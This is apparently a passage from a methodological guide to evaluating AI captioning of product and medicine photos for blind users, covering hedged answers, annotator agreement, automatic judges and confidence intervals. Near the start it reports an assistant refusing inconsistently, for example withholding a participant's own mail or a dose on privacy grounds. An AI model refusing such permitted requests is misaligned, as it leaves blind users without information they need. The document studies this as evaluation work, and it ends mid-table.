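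It was also inconsistent about what counted as sensitive. It read one participant a complete letter with details of his salary but refused to read another participant's mail. It read out some medical labels with the participant's full name on them. It refused to describe someone's appearance for one man, but did so when he accidentally misspelled his request.

This matters for medicines because a pharmacy label normally carries the patient's name. Annotators should record whether the stated reason for each refusal was unreadable print, privacy or medical caution, or whether no reason was given. A refusal meant to protect privacy still withholds information the user needs when the prescription is her own. To measure the inconsistency, the evaluator can ask for the dose on each of the invented pharmacy labels in three different wordings and count the labels for which the model answers some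 wordings but not others.

A basic follow-up test needs at least two questions for each photograph, one about something it shows and one about something it doesn't. Blind participants should word the questions. The evaluator should send the caption with each question, as the app would, and repeat some questions without it to see whether a mistake in the caption carries over into later answers.

If the model asks for another view, the evaluator can supply one of the extra photographs that participants took while looking for a date or a dose. The annotator then marks the whole exchange, recording whether the user got the right fact, how many questions it took and whether she heard anything false. The number of questions matters, since one participant who reported no errors in an exchange still complained that getting all the information was "like pulling teeth".

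### How to mark "probably Diet Coke"

Some users want an uncertain answer instead of a refusal. One participant in the diary study wanted the app to say that it couldn't be sure but that something was "probably" the case, and another asked for best-effort estimates with caveats. In the study by Huh and colleagues, expert describers also often combined a guess with a warning, for example that the colour suggested pasta sauce but the label wasn't fully legible.

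The simplest way to mark a hedged answer is to judge the value as if the hedge were absent and then add the note "hedged". "Probably Diet Coke" is right if the photograph shows a can of Diet Coke with a legible name, a wrong value if it shows a can of Coke Zero, and an invented detail if nothing in the photograph identifies the drink. A hedged error still counts as an error because the listener may ignore the "probably", but the hedge does give her a reason to check.

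The evaluator can then calculate the results twice, counting hedged answers first as answers and then as refusals. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 without hedging and 30 with a hedge. It gets 67 of the unhedged answers and 18 of the hedged ones right.

| How hedged answers count | Coverage | Error rate among answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| As answers | 100% | 15% |
| As refusals | 70% | 4.3% |

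If one model beats another under both methods, the choice between them doesn't depend on how hedges are scored. For doses and allergens, the main result should always count hedged values as answers, since someone who hears "probably 200 mg" may well take the tablet.

It also helps to check whether hedged answers are wrong more often than flat ones. In this example, 96% of the flat answers and 60% of the hedged ones are right, so "probably" is a useful warning. Some models may write "appears to be" in almost every caption. If those captions are right as often as the others, the phrase is no use to the listener as a warning, and the evaluator should stop treating it as a hedge.

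Many of the most useful answers withhold only the doubtful fact. Suppose a box of ibuprofen has a blurred but partly legible strength of 400 mg. An all-fields score passes only the first of these answers:

| Answer | Result |
|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen tablets, 400 mg" | Complete |
| "Ibuprofen tablets, but I can't read the strength" | Incomplete, and says so |
| "Ibuprofen tablets" | Incomplete without saying so |
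| "Ibuprofen tablets, 200 mg" | Contains something false |

Publishing the number of answers in each row gives a model credit for acknowledging that information is missing, without treating the answer as complete. The evaluator should also report coverage separately for each field. A model that always names the brand but always declines to give the variety has 50% coverage across the two fields but zero coverage of varieties, so it can't tell a user whether a can holds pears or peaches.

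## Getting annotators to agree, and checking automatic judges

Two careful people can mark the same caption differently, as they might with the caption that said "oatmeal packets" but left out "instant". If each marks half the captions, some of the difference in scores between the halves comes from the annotators, so the evaluator has to measure how well annotators agree.

### Marking the same answers twice

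A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Write the rules down, each with an answer that passes and a similar one that fails.
2. Ask all the annotators to mark the same trial batch without discussing it.
3. Calculate their agreement from these first marks.
4. Adjudicate each disagreement and note its cause: a slip, a gap in the rules, or a real ambiguity.
5. Revise the rules and re-mark every earlier answer that a revision affects.
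6. Repeat with a fresh batch until agreement is good enough, and publish the figure from the last fresh batch.
7. In the main round, ask two people to mark a random fifth of the answers independently, plus every answer about a medicine or an allergen.

The agreement figure has to come from the annotators' first marks, because once they have settled their differences they agree on everything. Step 5 is tedious and easy to skip, but if the annotators decide on the third day that "tablets" is not enough for slow-release tablets, some of the captions they passed on the first day now have the wrong mark.

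Somil and colleagues used a method worth copying to settle disagreements over their prescription records. The reviewer saw both annotators' values and their notes on the evidence, but not who had written which, so that an annotator's seniority could not influence the decision.

After their trial batch, Garg and colleagues each worked alone and marked doubtful captions "maybe" for the team to discuss. This takes little extra work and deals with the cases an annotator knows are hard. It can't catch mistakes when the annotator feels sure, so some double marking should continue to the end.

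One person should also mark all the models' answers about a given photograph, so that a strict annotator lowers every model's score alike, not just the scores of the models assigned to her.

### What to hide from annotators

Garg's team replaced the models' names with letters and hid the labels for blur, framing and rotation from the annotators. Their main result compares clear photographs with poor ones. An annotator who sees "blurred" beside a caption may excuse a missing flavour or look harder for mistakes, and either response would distort that comparison.

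Hiding these things works only partly. Anyone who looks at the photograph can see the blur. Models also have recognisable styles. Several of Llama's published captions are lists with headings such as "Object Type" and "Brand", which an annotator would soon learn to spot. The evaluator can remove the formatting before marking begins, and reassign the models' letters for each photograph so that annotators don't form an opinion of "Model C".

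### Why 92% agreement can be poor

Suppose two annotators mark the same 100 answers, and each decides that 95 are correct.

| | Second annotator: correct | Second annotator: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: correct** | 91 | 4 |
| **First annotator: wrong** | 4 | 1 |

The annotators agreed on 92 answers, but they agreed on only one of the nine that at least one of them marked wrong. That is very poor agreement for a test meant to find errors.

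Raw agreement hides the problem because two people who mark nearly everything correct will agree most of the time by chance. If each marked 95% of answers correct at random, both would choose "correct" on 90.25% of answers (0.95 × 0.95) and "wrong" on 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), so they would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators actually used:

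kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The annotators disagreed on 8% of the answers, and chance would produce disagreement on 9.5%, so alpha is also about 0.16. Unlike Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators, alpha works for any number. It can also be calculated when marks are missing, and it can count a disagreement between "negligible" and "dangerous" as larger than one between "harmful" and "dangerous", which makes it the better choice for severity grades. By a common convention, an alpha of 0.8 is good enough and anything below about 0.67 is too low to rely on.

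Both coefficients are unstable when errors are rare. If the two annotators had still marked five answers wrong each, but agreed on two of them instead of one, kappa would have been 0.37 instead of 0.16. The evaluator should publish the table of counts with the coefficient so that readers can see how few errors it is based on.

### How reliable the published marks are

| Study | What people marked | Published agreement |
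|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Whether each caption was correct | Alpha of 0.859 on 200 captions |
| Somil and colleagues | The contents of the reference records | 96% exact match on all the records |
| Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues | Whether captions and answers were true and complete | No coefficient in their account of the coding |

Four researchers marked the same 200 captions, from 50 randomly chosen photographs, and their agreement was good (alpha = 0.859). About 70% of all the captions in the study passed. If the trial batch had a similar mix, two researchers typically disagreed on about 6% of captions. GPT-4.1 beat Gemini by only 3.2 points on the low-quality photographs, so that lead depends on the researchers having been equally strict with both models. Hiding the models' names made this more likely.

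However, the figure covers only 2.7% of the 7,436 captions and combines easy ones with hard ones. On high-quality photographs, GPT-4.1 failed just 11 times out of 729, and a single alpha doesn't show whether the researchers would have agreed on which 11 captions were failures.

The 96% for prescriptions instead measures how often two annotators, working separately, wrote the same thing in the record. Raw agreement is a fair measure for a copied value such as a medicine's name, because two people are unlikely to match by chance. It is less informative about the legibility labels. Judging from the published results, partial and blurred fields made up only about 8% of the fields with anything to read, so the annotators could have disagreed on half of those and still reached 96% overall.

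Garg and colleagues have no agreement figure for their product records because the second researcher checked the first one's entries instead of answering independently.

The diary study has the same limitation. Three researchers coded two of the 20 diaries together and divided up the rest. One of them then reviewed all the codes and checked them with the others, which probably made the codes consistent. But the headline finding, that 22.2% of answers to follow-up questions contained something false, depends on judgements about which questions the photograph could answer and which details were wrong. Without independent coding, readers can't tell how much another team's figure might differ.

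### Agreement by field and by severity grade

A single agreement coefficient can hide disagreement on one field by combining it with fields that are easier to mark. Suppose two annotators agree on the product type in 98 captions out of 100, the brand in 99 and the variety, such as pears or peaches, in 82. Their overall agreement is 93%, although they disagree on the variety in 18 captions. Calculating agreement for each field would show the evaluator that the rules for marking varieties need checking.

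Severity grades need their own agreement figure because people find them harder to assign, as the pharmacists' low agreement on severity showed. An evaluator who fixes the grades in advance should still check that annotators apply the same grade to the same error.

Dangerous errors are usually too rare for a random sample to show whether annotators agree on them. If 1,000 answers contain 12 dangerous errors, a random fifth will include about two or three, which is too few for a meaningful agreement coefficient. Having two annotators mark every answer about medicines and allergens costs more, but it covers most of the answers where an annotator's mistake could hide a dangerous mistake by the model.

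### Disagreements that no rule settles, and the part blind people can play

Better rules won't remove every disagreement. One annotator accepts "chicken corn soup" for a can of chicken corn chowder and another doesn't, though both have read the label correctly. They disagree about whether the difference in name would change what a cook does, and blind cooks can answer that better than either annotator.

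If the blind cooks also disagree, the evaluator can keep both marks and calculate the score twice, counting the disputed captions first as failures and then as passes. If 740 of 1,000 captions pass, 230 fail and 30 stay in dispute, the score lies between 74% and 77%. Choosing one mark for each of the 30 would make the score look more exact than it is.

Everyone on Garg's team was sighted, which they acknowledge made it more important to start from blind people's accounts. They also point out the basic difficulty, that the people who matter most can't see what the annotators have to judge. A detailed reference record removes much of this difficulty. Once sighted people have recorded the verified facts and what the photograph shows, a blind annotator can mark a field by comparing two pieces of text with a screen reader. She can decide whether an answer gave the variety, whether a name is close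 enough and whether a description is too general. Only claims that the record doesn't cover, such as the colour of the box, need a sighted annotator.

Blind people have more often taken part in research on descriptions by rating them. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), blind and low-vision participants scored descriptions on five-point scales. Most spent 1.5 to 2.5 hours and were paid $75. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) used ratings of the description's overall value, how well it let the person picture the image, whether it included relevant details and whether it avoided irrelevant ones.

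None of these ratings measures whether a caption is accurate. A person who can't see the photograph may give full marks to a vivid, well-organised caption that names the wrong soup. The same problem affects automatic scores trained on such ratings, like the one in *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025). Usefulness ratings should be reported alongside the accuracy score rather than averaged into it.

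### Why caption scores can pass the wrong variety

Marking thousands of captions by hand is slow, so evaluators have long wanted to automate it. Older measures such as BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr compare a caption's words with those of human-written reference captions. If the reference is "a can of sliced pears in light syrup", the same caption with "peaches" instead of "pears" gets 0.88 on a simple word-overlap score from 0 to 1 (F1). The caption "canned pears", which correctly names the fruit, gets 0.20.

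Garg and colleagues also cite research by Kapur and Kreiss, who found that scores based on human-written references are biased against blind and low-vision people. Kapur and Kreiss call for evaluation methods that start from the needs of each group of users.

CLIPScore needs no reference caption. It uses CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with text, to turn the photograph and the caption into lists of numbers, and measures how similar the lists are. The original paper, *CLIPScore* (2021), tested whether the score could detect a single wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". Those two objects look different, whereas a can of pears and a can of peaches from the same brand may differ only in one word and a small picture.

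Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) ran a harder test in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*. They took 38,383 questions about pictures that a model had answered wrongly, and turned each into two sentences, one with the right answer and one with the model's answer. CLIPScore failed to rank the right sentence first in 46% of pairs, while guessing would fail in 50%. Two similar scores did no better. People failed in 15% of the pairs they judged. Some of these failures may come from badly worded sentences, since human checkers rejected about 13% of a sample, but that can't explain the 31-point gap between CLIPScore and people.

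On questions about brands, CLIPScore barely distinguished true sentences from false ones, with averages of 0.458 and 0.440. On "how many" questions, it scored false sentences slightly higher than true ones, which suggests it would struggle to tell a single can from a 12-pack.

Blur can also lower the similarity CLIPScore measures between a photograph and an accurate caption. A study of image quality that used CLIPScore would therefore partly measure the metric's own weakness on poor photographs. Garg and colleagues gave this as a reason for rejecting the metric.

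A program can instead check each field for an exact match with the record, but this errs by rejecting correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching accepted none of 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of 115 correct ones (42%), largely because they used different words. A looser rule, which accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, cut false rejections to 19 but accepted two of the wrong answers. On packages, a rule like that would match "Coke" with "Diet Coke" and "milk" with "free from milk". A good list of accepted names in the record should reduce false rejections while keeping the exact-match rule.

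### Language models as judges

The newest method uses a second AI model, called a judge, to check whether the first model's answer is right. A judge can count "soft drink" as a match for "soda", which exact matching can't. Garg and colleagues decided against one because earlier research had found that judges can be too lenient on open-ended answers, and they feared a judge would accept near-misses such as "Diet Coke" for Coke Zero.

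Later evidence suggests they were right to worry. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in good answers to 600 questions and instructions about pictures. Some errors replaced an object with a similar one, some replaced a specific term with a broader one ("vehicle" for "Tesla"), and some removed an important detail. These closely resemble wrong values, overly general answers and omissions. People checked that each planted error deserved a lower mark. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5.

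| What the judge had to do | Planted errors it missed |
|---|---|
| Score an answer on its own | 25–48% |
| Score an answer beside a correct reference answer | 15–22% |
| Choose between the original and the altered answer | 12–23% |

The range in each row covers the different judges and, in the first and last rows, different instructions. When judges scored answers on their own, listing the aspects to check reduced the misses from 32–48% to 25–38%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged.

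The method in the last row, which Khan and colleagues recommend, doesn't suit a test of product captions. If one model says "peaches" and another says "plums", a judge can choose the better caption without noticing that the can holds pears. The middle row is closer to what an evaluator with a reference record would do. In that row, the judges still gave full marks to between one in seven and one in five of the flawed answers. The conditions were favourable, because the reference differed from the flawed answer only in the planted error. When the researchers reworded the references, Gemini's misses rose from 15% to 19%.

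Newer models now outperform all four judges, and the pictures were not taken by blind people, so the percentages won't apply to this task. An evaluator can still use the method by taking correct captions, swapping in the wrong names already listed in the reference record, and counting how many the judge catches.

Automatic judges can be too lenient or too strict. Among the three best small models in *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the mistakes were wrong answers accepted as right. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. It failed answers that were true but not specific enough, which the human annotators had passed. Under the rules for product captions, "a can of fruit" should fail for that reason, so the same judge might look accurate on those captions. Because a judge's strictness or leniency depends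 partly on the rules, it has to be checked under the rules of each test.

Raw agreement also overstates how well the judge did in the legal test. The judge and the human annotators agreed on 88.3% of answers, but the published counts give a kappa of about 0.74. Kappa between the two annotators was 0.88.

A judge with a reference answer can also repeat that answer's mistakes. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes a test in which five models were given slightly altered, false solutions to physics problems. Sometimes all five rejected a correct answer solely because it didn't match the false solution. If an annotator records 200 mg for a box of 100 mg tablets, a judge may well fail every model that read the box correctly. When a judge rejects the same value from several models, someone should check the package again.

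Using several judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge made 84 errors with high confidence, and the median score of a panel of three other models repeated 73 of them. Averaging many runs of the same judge removes the random variation between runs but leaves any consistent bias, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* explains.

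### Correcting a judge's count

If people have marked some of the same answers, the evaluator can estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust its total. This takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. They state it for the share of answers judged correct, but it works equally well for the share flagged as wrong:

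true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 20% of 1,000 answers as wrong, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. The true error rate is then (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.15 ÷ 0.65, or about 23%. As a check, if 231 answers are wrong, the judge flags about 162 of them and about 38 of the 769 right answers, which makes 200.

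The correction raises this judge's raw count when more than about 14% of answers are wrong and lowers it when fewer are. If the judge flagged 5% of a very good model's answers, the formula would give an error rate of zero, because false alarms alone could account for every flag.

An automatic judge that misses most faults is nearly useless as evidence of safety. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which checked conversations with an AI agent that handled transactions, caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault, and in one case it reported none. When a judge reports no faults, no correction to its count can recover the true number.

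The corrected figure also needs a margin of error that includes uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. Suppose people mark 430 random answers by hand, find about 100 of them wrong, and use these marks to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the judge then marks 1,000 other answers as above, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about 18% to 29% for the error rate. The 430 human marks alone give a narrower interval, about 19% to 27%. In this example, using the judge makes the estimate less precise, even if it marks a million more answers.

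A more accurate judge, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, would beat the human marks alone once it had marked enough answers. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbots, and none was accurate enough to beat human marking. On an easier set of comparisons, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. An evaluator should calculate whether a judge would beat human marking before paying for it.

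*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring the judge once and applying the same correction to every model can give badly wrong results. Suppose two models each get 20% of their answers wrong, but the second makes more plausible mistakes, so the judge catches 80% of the first model's errors and only 60% of the second's. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of correct answers (a specificity of 95%), it flags 20% of the first model's answers and 16% of the second's. Correcting both with the average sensitivity of 70% gives error rates of 23% and 17%. The correction therefore widens the apparent gap between two equally accurate models from four points to six.

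Fiedler found larger differences than this in real data. He summarises a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.65 in the example above and zero for a judge that does no better than chance. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. A second judge showed the same pattern. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models put the worse one ahead with high confidence. The human-marked sample therefore needs to include enough answers from every model in the comparison.

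*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. The judge recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. They calculated the margin of error by resampling whole papers, because comments on one paper are not independent. For product captions, the equivalent is to resample products. The researchers also had to assume that the judge was equally accurate on pairs of human comments, which their checks had not included.

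A judge's sensitivity can also vary by field and kind of error. A judge with 70% sensitivity overall might catch every can of green beans called "spark plugs" but miss most of the pears called "peaches". The evaluator should measure sensitivity separately for brands, varieties, doses and omissions, using answers that weren't used to write the judge's instructions. The formula also treats the human marks as correct, so using a judge can't fix a test whose annotators disagree.

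A judge can still save work by flagging answers for people to check first. In the example of 1,000 answers, people could mark all 200 flagged answers and confirm 162 errors. They could then mark a random 200 of the 800 unflagged answers and find about 17 more, which implies about 69 errors among all 800. This takes 400 human marks instead of 1,000, and the estimated total doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts being right. People should check every answer about medicines and allergens, flagged or not, because a judge can easily miss one wrong digit in an otherwise perfect caption, and that error is dangerous for the user.

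## Calculating the results and reading them

Garg and colleagues gave their four models the same prompt and collected one caption from each model for every photograph. The prompt asked for the type of container, the product, brand and variety, and visual features such as colour. A caption passed only if it matched every field in the reference record.

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini | Llama | Molmo |
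|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Low-quality, all | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Some of the mistakes on flawed photographs were far off. Given a blurred photograph of a can of Great Value light red kidney beans, GPT-4.1 identified it correctly, but Gemini described sliced strawberries, Llama tomato soup and Molmo turkey chili.

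A test on clear photographs alone would have shown little difference between Llama and Molmo, since Molmo got only five more captions right. On the flawed photographs, Llama got 90 more right. Much of that difference comes from rotation, which Molmo handled far worse than the other three models did.

Photo quality may not explain the whole drop, because the clear and flawed photographs show different products. About 47% of the clear photographs show a rounded label, such as one on a can or bottle, compared with 29% of the flawed ones.

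### Rounded labels and blocks of text

In both clear and flawed photographs, all four models did slightly better on products with rounded labels than on products with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text. This may be because cans and bottles hold more familiar products.

Large text panels, such as nutrition labels, mainly affected Molmo. Its accuracy on clear photographs fell from 87.4% with neither feature to 73.3% with a text panel, but the second figure is based on only 30 photographs. Garg and colleagues suspect that the models give too much weight to legible text and too little to the rest of the package.

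They also report that Gemini, Llama and Molmo did worse on photographs showing both features, such as those of the back of a can. On clear photographs with both, each model fell to 77.8%, or seven out of nine, but nine photographs are too few to establish a drop. On the 40 flawed photographs with both features, the three models scored 0.4 to 4.6 points lower than on flawed photographs with neither.

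### Turning odds into accuracy

Garg and colleagues used logistic regression to separate the effects of the different flaws. This method estimates how each factor changes the odds of a right answer while holding the others constant. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so a model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1.

According to the regression, blur cuts the odds by 88%. This is easy to misread as an 88% fall in accuracy. The published coefficients give the real change for GPT-4.1, in a photograph with no other flaw of a product that has neither a rounded label nor a text panel:

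1. The starting value, or intercept, is 3.6402. This is the natural logarithm of the odds, so the odds are e^3.6402, or about 38.1 to 1.
2. Accuracy is the odds divided by the odds plus 1. Here that is 38.1 ÷ 39.1, or 97.4%.
3. The coefficient for blur is −2.1414, which multiplies the odds by e^−2.1414, or 0.117. The new odds are about 4.48 to 1.
4. The new accuracy is 4.48 ÷ 5.48, or 81.7%.

Blur therefore costs about 16 percentage points. Wrong answers become seven times as common, rising from 2.6% to 18.3%.

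The same cut in odds can mean a large or a small loss, depending on the starting point. A text panel cuts the odds by 43.5%, which takes GPT-4.1 only from 97.4% to 95.6%. With the same cut, a model that starts at 50% would fall to 36%.

Comparing models by their odds can make the less affected model look more affected. Blur lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 19 points, from 98.4% to 79.0%, and Llama's by 37, from 85.7% to 48.4%. But in separate regressions for each model, blur cut GPT-4.1's odds by 93.8% and Llama's by only 84.3%. An evaluator who publishes a regression should convert its main results into predicted accuracy, because blind users are affected by how often a model is wrong.

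The regression gives Gemini 45% lower odds than GPT-4.1 of a correct answer, but that figure applies to photographs without blur, bad framing or rotation. A separate term for Gemini on blurred photographs cancels most of the gap. Where blur was the only flaw, Gemini got 113 of the 143 photographs right and GPT-4.1 got 112.

### When a photograph has more than one flaw

If blur and bad framing acted independently, their effects would multiply. GPT-4.1's odds of correctly identifying a product in a photograph with both flaws would fall to 38.1 × 0.117 × 0.156, or about 0.7 to 1, which is an accuracy of 41%. The regression adds an interaction term to correct the prediction when two flaws occur together. For blur and framing, this term multiplies the odds by 3.3, which raises the predicted accuracy to 70%. GPT-4.1's measured accuracy on photographs with both flaws was 71.1%.

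In the separate regression for GPT-4.1, bad framing lowers accuracy by 15 points on an otherwise clear photograph (98.4% to 83.3%) and by 9 points on a blurred one (79.0% to 70.4%). The second flaw lowers accuracy less than the first, but a user would still benefit from fixing it. This supports a weaker conclusion than that of Garg and colleagues, who conclude that once a photograph is bad enough, models struggle regardless of further damage.

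The second flaw may seem to do less harm partly because it was often milder, a result of how the researchers counted flaws. A photograph needed four votes for one flaw to enter the low-quality group, but any other flaw then needed only two votes to count. Of the 646 photographs that counted as blurred, 182 had only two or three votes for blur and were in the group because of another flaw. "Blur only" therefore means blur that nearly everyone noticed, while "blur and framing" includes badly framed photographs that only two people found blurred.

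The regression also treats the 7,436 captions as independent, although each photograph has four captions. A product that is hard for one model to identify is probably hard for the others, so the effects of blur and framing look more certain than they are. Those effects are large enough that they would still be significant after correcting for this, but weaker results, such as the interaction between all three flaws, might not be.

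### What is known about newer models

Newer models have superseded all four, so 74.9% is not an estimate of how well today's apps identify products. A non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found no published test of a newer model on these photographs. The nearest evidence comes from tests that differ from this one in important ways.

In the student project *Benchmarking and Evaluating Generative Large Vision Language Models Against Traditional OCR*, Mills used VizWiz photographs that contain text. GPT-5 Mini and a small open model clearly beat two conventional text readers. The published summary gives no scores, and the marking was lenient because it accepted any answer that contained the reference answer.

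For *VisAssist*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 13,413 short videos from visually impaired volunteers, who asked a question aloud as they filmed. An AI judge scored the models' answers from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.36 when the video showed the answer and between 2.48 and 2.95 when the key information was blurred, cut off, covered or otherwise unreadable. On questions that required reading text, it averaged 3.37 and GPT-4o averaged 2.54. These scores can't be converted into a share of correct answers, and both models are now old. The most relevant finding is that models could not tell missing information from badly captured information, so they tended to answer anyway.

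*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection of 47 hours of video, most of it from visually impaired people. The collection mainly concerns getting around safely, but one part would also suit product tests because it checks whether a model warns the user when the camera's view becomes unreliable.

The tests that include the newest models don't use photographs taken by blind people. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Claude Haiku 5.5 picked out a named product on 94% of shelves seen from the front and 89% of those seen at an angle. GPT-6 Luna scored 93% and 85%. Each view had 72 questions, so the drops amount to only about four and six questions. Small current models can read ordinary packaging in good pictures, but nobody seems to have published how much of the accuracy gap between clear and flawed photographs remains.

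An evaluator could test each model on the photographs and reference records that Garg and colleagues released, which would mean marking 1,859 new captions per model. One condition should use the original prompt so that the scores are comparable with theirs, even though that prompt bans any mention of blur and so would be a poor choice for an app. Because the photographs are now public in two collections, a high score would need to be checked on newly taken ones.

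### How much a score could vary by chance

GPT-4.1's score of 98.5% comes from one set of 729 photographs, and another set of similar photographs would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. If researchers drew many such sets and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

The Wilson formula works well for scores near 100%:

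limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share correct, n is the number of photographs and z is 1.96. The first four rows of the table apply the formula to the published counts, and the last row is invented.

| Result | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, clear photographs | 718 of 729 | 98.5% | 97.3–99.2% |
| GPT-4.1, flawed photographs | 846 of 1,130 | 74.9% | 72.3–77.3% |
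| GPT-4.1, blur and rotation | 43 of 75 | 57.3% | 46.1–67.9% |
| Gemini, clear photographs, rounded label and text panel | 7 of 9 | 77.8% | 45.3–93.7% |
| A model tested on medicines | 60 of 60 | 100% | 94.0–100% |

The third row helps explain why GPT-4.1 did worse on photographs with blur and rotation (57.3%) than on those with blur, rotation and bad framing (63.6%), even though cutting off part of the label can hardly have helped. The badly framed group has 132 photographs and an interval of 55.2% to 71.3%, so chance could easily account for the difference.

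In the last row, the model made no errors on 60 medicines, each photographed once. By the 3/n rule from the sampling plan, the highest plausible error rate is 5%, or one medicine in 20. (The Wilson limit is 6% because it allows for uncertainty in both directions.) The evaluator can accurately report "no errors in 60", but this result doesn't justify calling the model "safe for medicines". Lowering the 3/n limit to 1% would require testing 300 medicines without an error.

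These intervals cover only random variation from sampling. They don't allow for inconsistent marking, or for the 566 difficult photographs that the researchers had to leave out because they could not verify them.

### Several photographs of one product

Suppose three people each photograph the same 60 cleaning products, and a model captions 90% of the 180 photographs correctly. An interval that treats the photographs as independent would extend about 4.4 points either way, which is too narrow because three pictures of one product are not independent tests.

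The evaluator can estimate how many independent photographs the set is worth:

effective number = photographs ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of photographs of each product, and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.7, the 180 photographs give only as much information as 75 independent ones (180 ÷ 2.4), and the interval widens to about 6.8 points either way.

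Results for the same product usually differ from one photograph to another. In one photograph of a box of Mucinex, half of the "M" was outside the frame, and all four models failed. In a second photograph, taken with the camera moved slightly, the whole letter was visible and three of the four models passed, although the picture was still blurred and turned sideways.

The bootstrap method avoids the need to estimate r. A program draws 60 products at random from the 60 in the test, allowing repeats, and calculates the accuracy on all the photographs of the products it drew. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. One person's photographs may share a flaw such as camera shake, so the evaluator should also try drawing participants instead of products and report the wider of the two intervals. The bootstrap doesn't work for a perfect score, because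 every draw would also be perfect. In that case the evaluator should use the 3/n rule, with the number of products as n.

### Repeated runs

A model can give different captions for the same photograph. Garg and colleagues set their models to allow some random variation in wording and took one caption for each photograph, so each score depends partly on chance and might differ in a second run. Somil and colleagues reduced the effect of chance by averaging three runs.

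Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model keeps making the same mistakes, which matters to users. Suppose two models each caption 100 products five times, and both are right 90% of the time. The first gets the same ten products wrong in every run. The second has a 10% chance of error on each caption, whatever the product, so it gets only about 59 products right all five times (0.9^5). A user who asks the second model twice about a product may hear two different answers and become suspicious, whereas the first model would just repeat its mistake. The evaluator should therefore report how many products each model identified correctly in every run, in some runs and in none.

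Consistency is not evidence of accuracy. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four models could tell which way each letter E pointed on eye charts. The models were 96% to 100% consistent with themselves, but their accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%. When a model was wrong, it tended to give one particular direction. Similarly, a model that always answers "200 mg" when the strength on a tablet package is unreadable would look dependable in a consistency test.

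Repeated runs don't enlarge the sample either, since five runs on 60 medicines still cover only 60 medicines. The evaluator should also record the exact version of each model and the date of the run. Google offered no dated version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so nobody who repeats the test can be certain of using the same model.

### Comparing two models on the same photographs

On the flawed photographs, GPT-4.1 got 846 right and Gemini 810, a lead of 36 photographs or 3.2 points. Their separate intervals overlap (72.3–77.3% and 69.0–74.2%), but this doesn't settle whether the lead is real. Both models saw the same photographs, and the ones that both got right, or both got wrong, don't help to separate them. What matters is how often only one of them was right:

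interval for the difference = (b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

Here b is the number of photographs that only GPT-4.1 got right, c is the number that only Gemini got right, and n is 1,130. The published totals fix b − c at 36 but don't give b and c separately. Two possibilities show why they matter:

| Only GPT-4.1 right | Only Gemini right | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 118 | 82 | 0.7 to 5.6 points |
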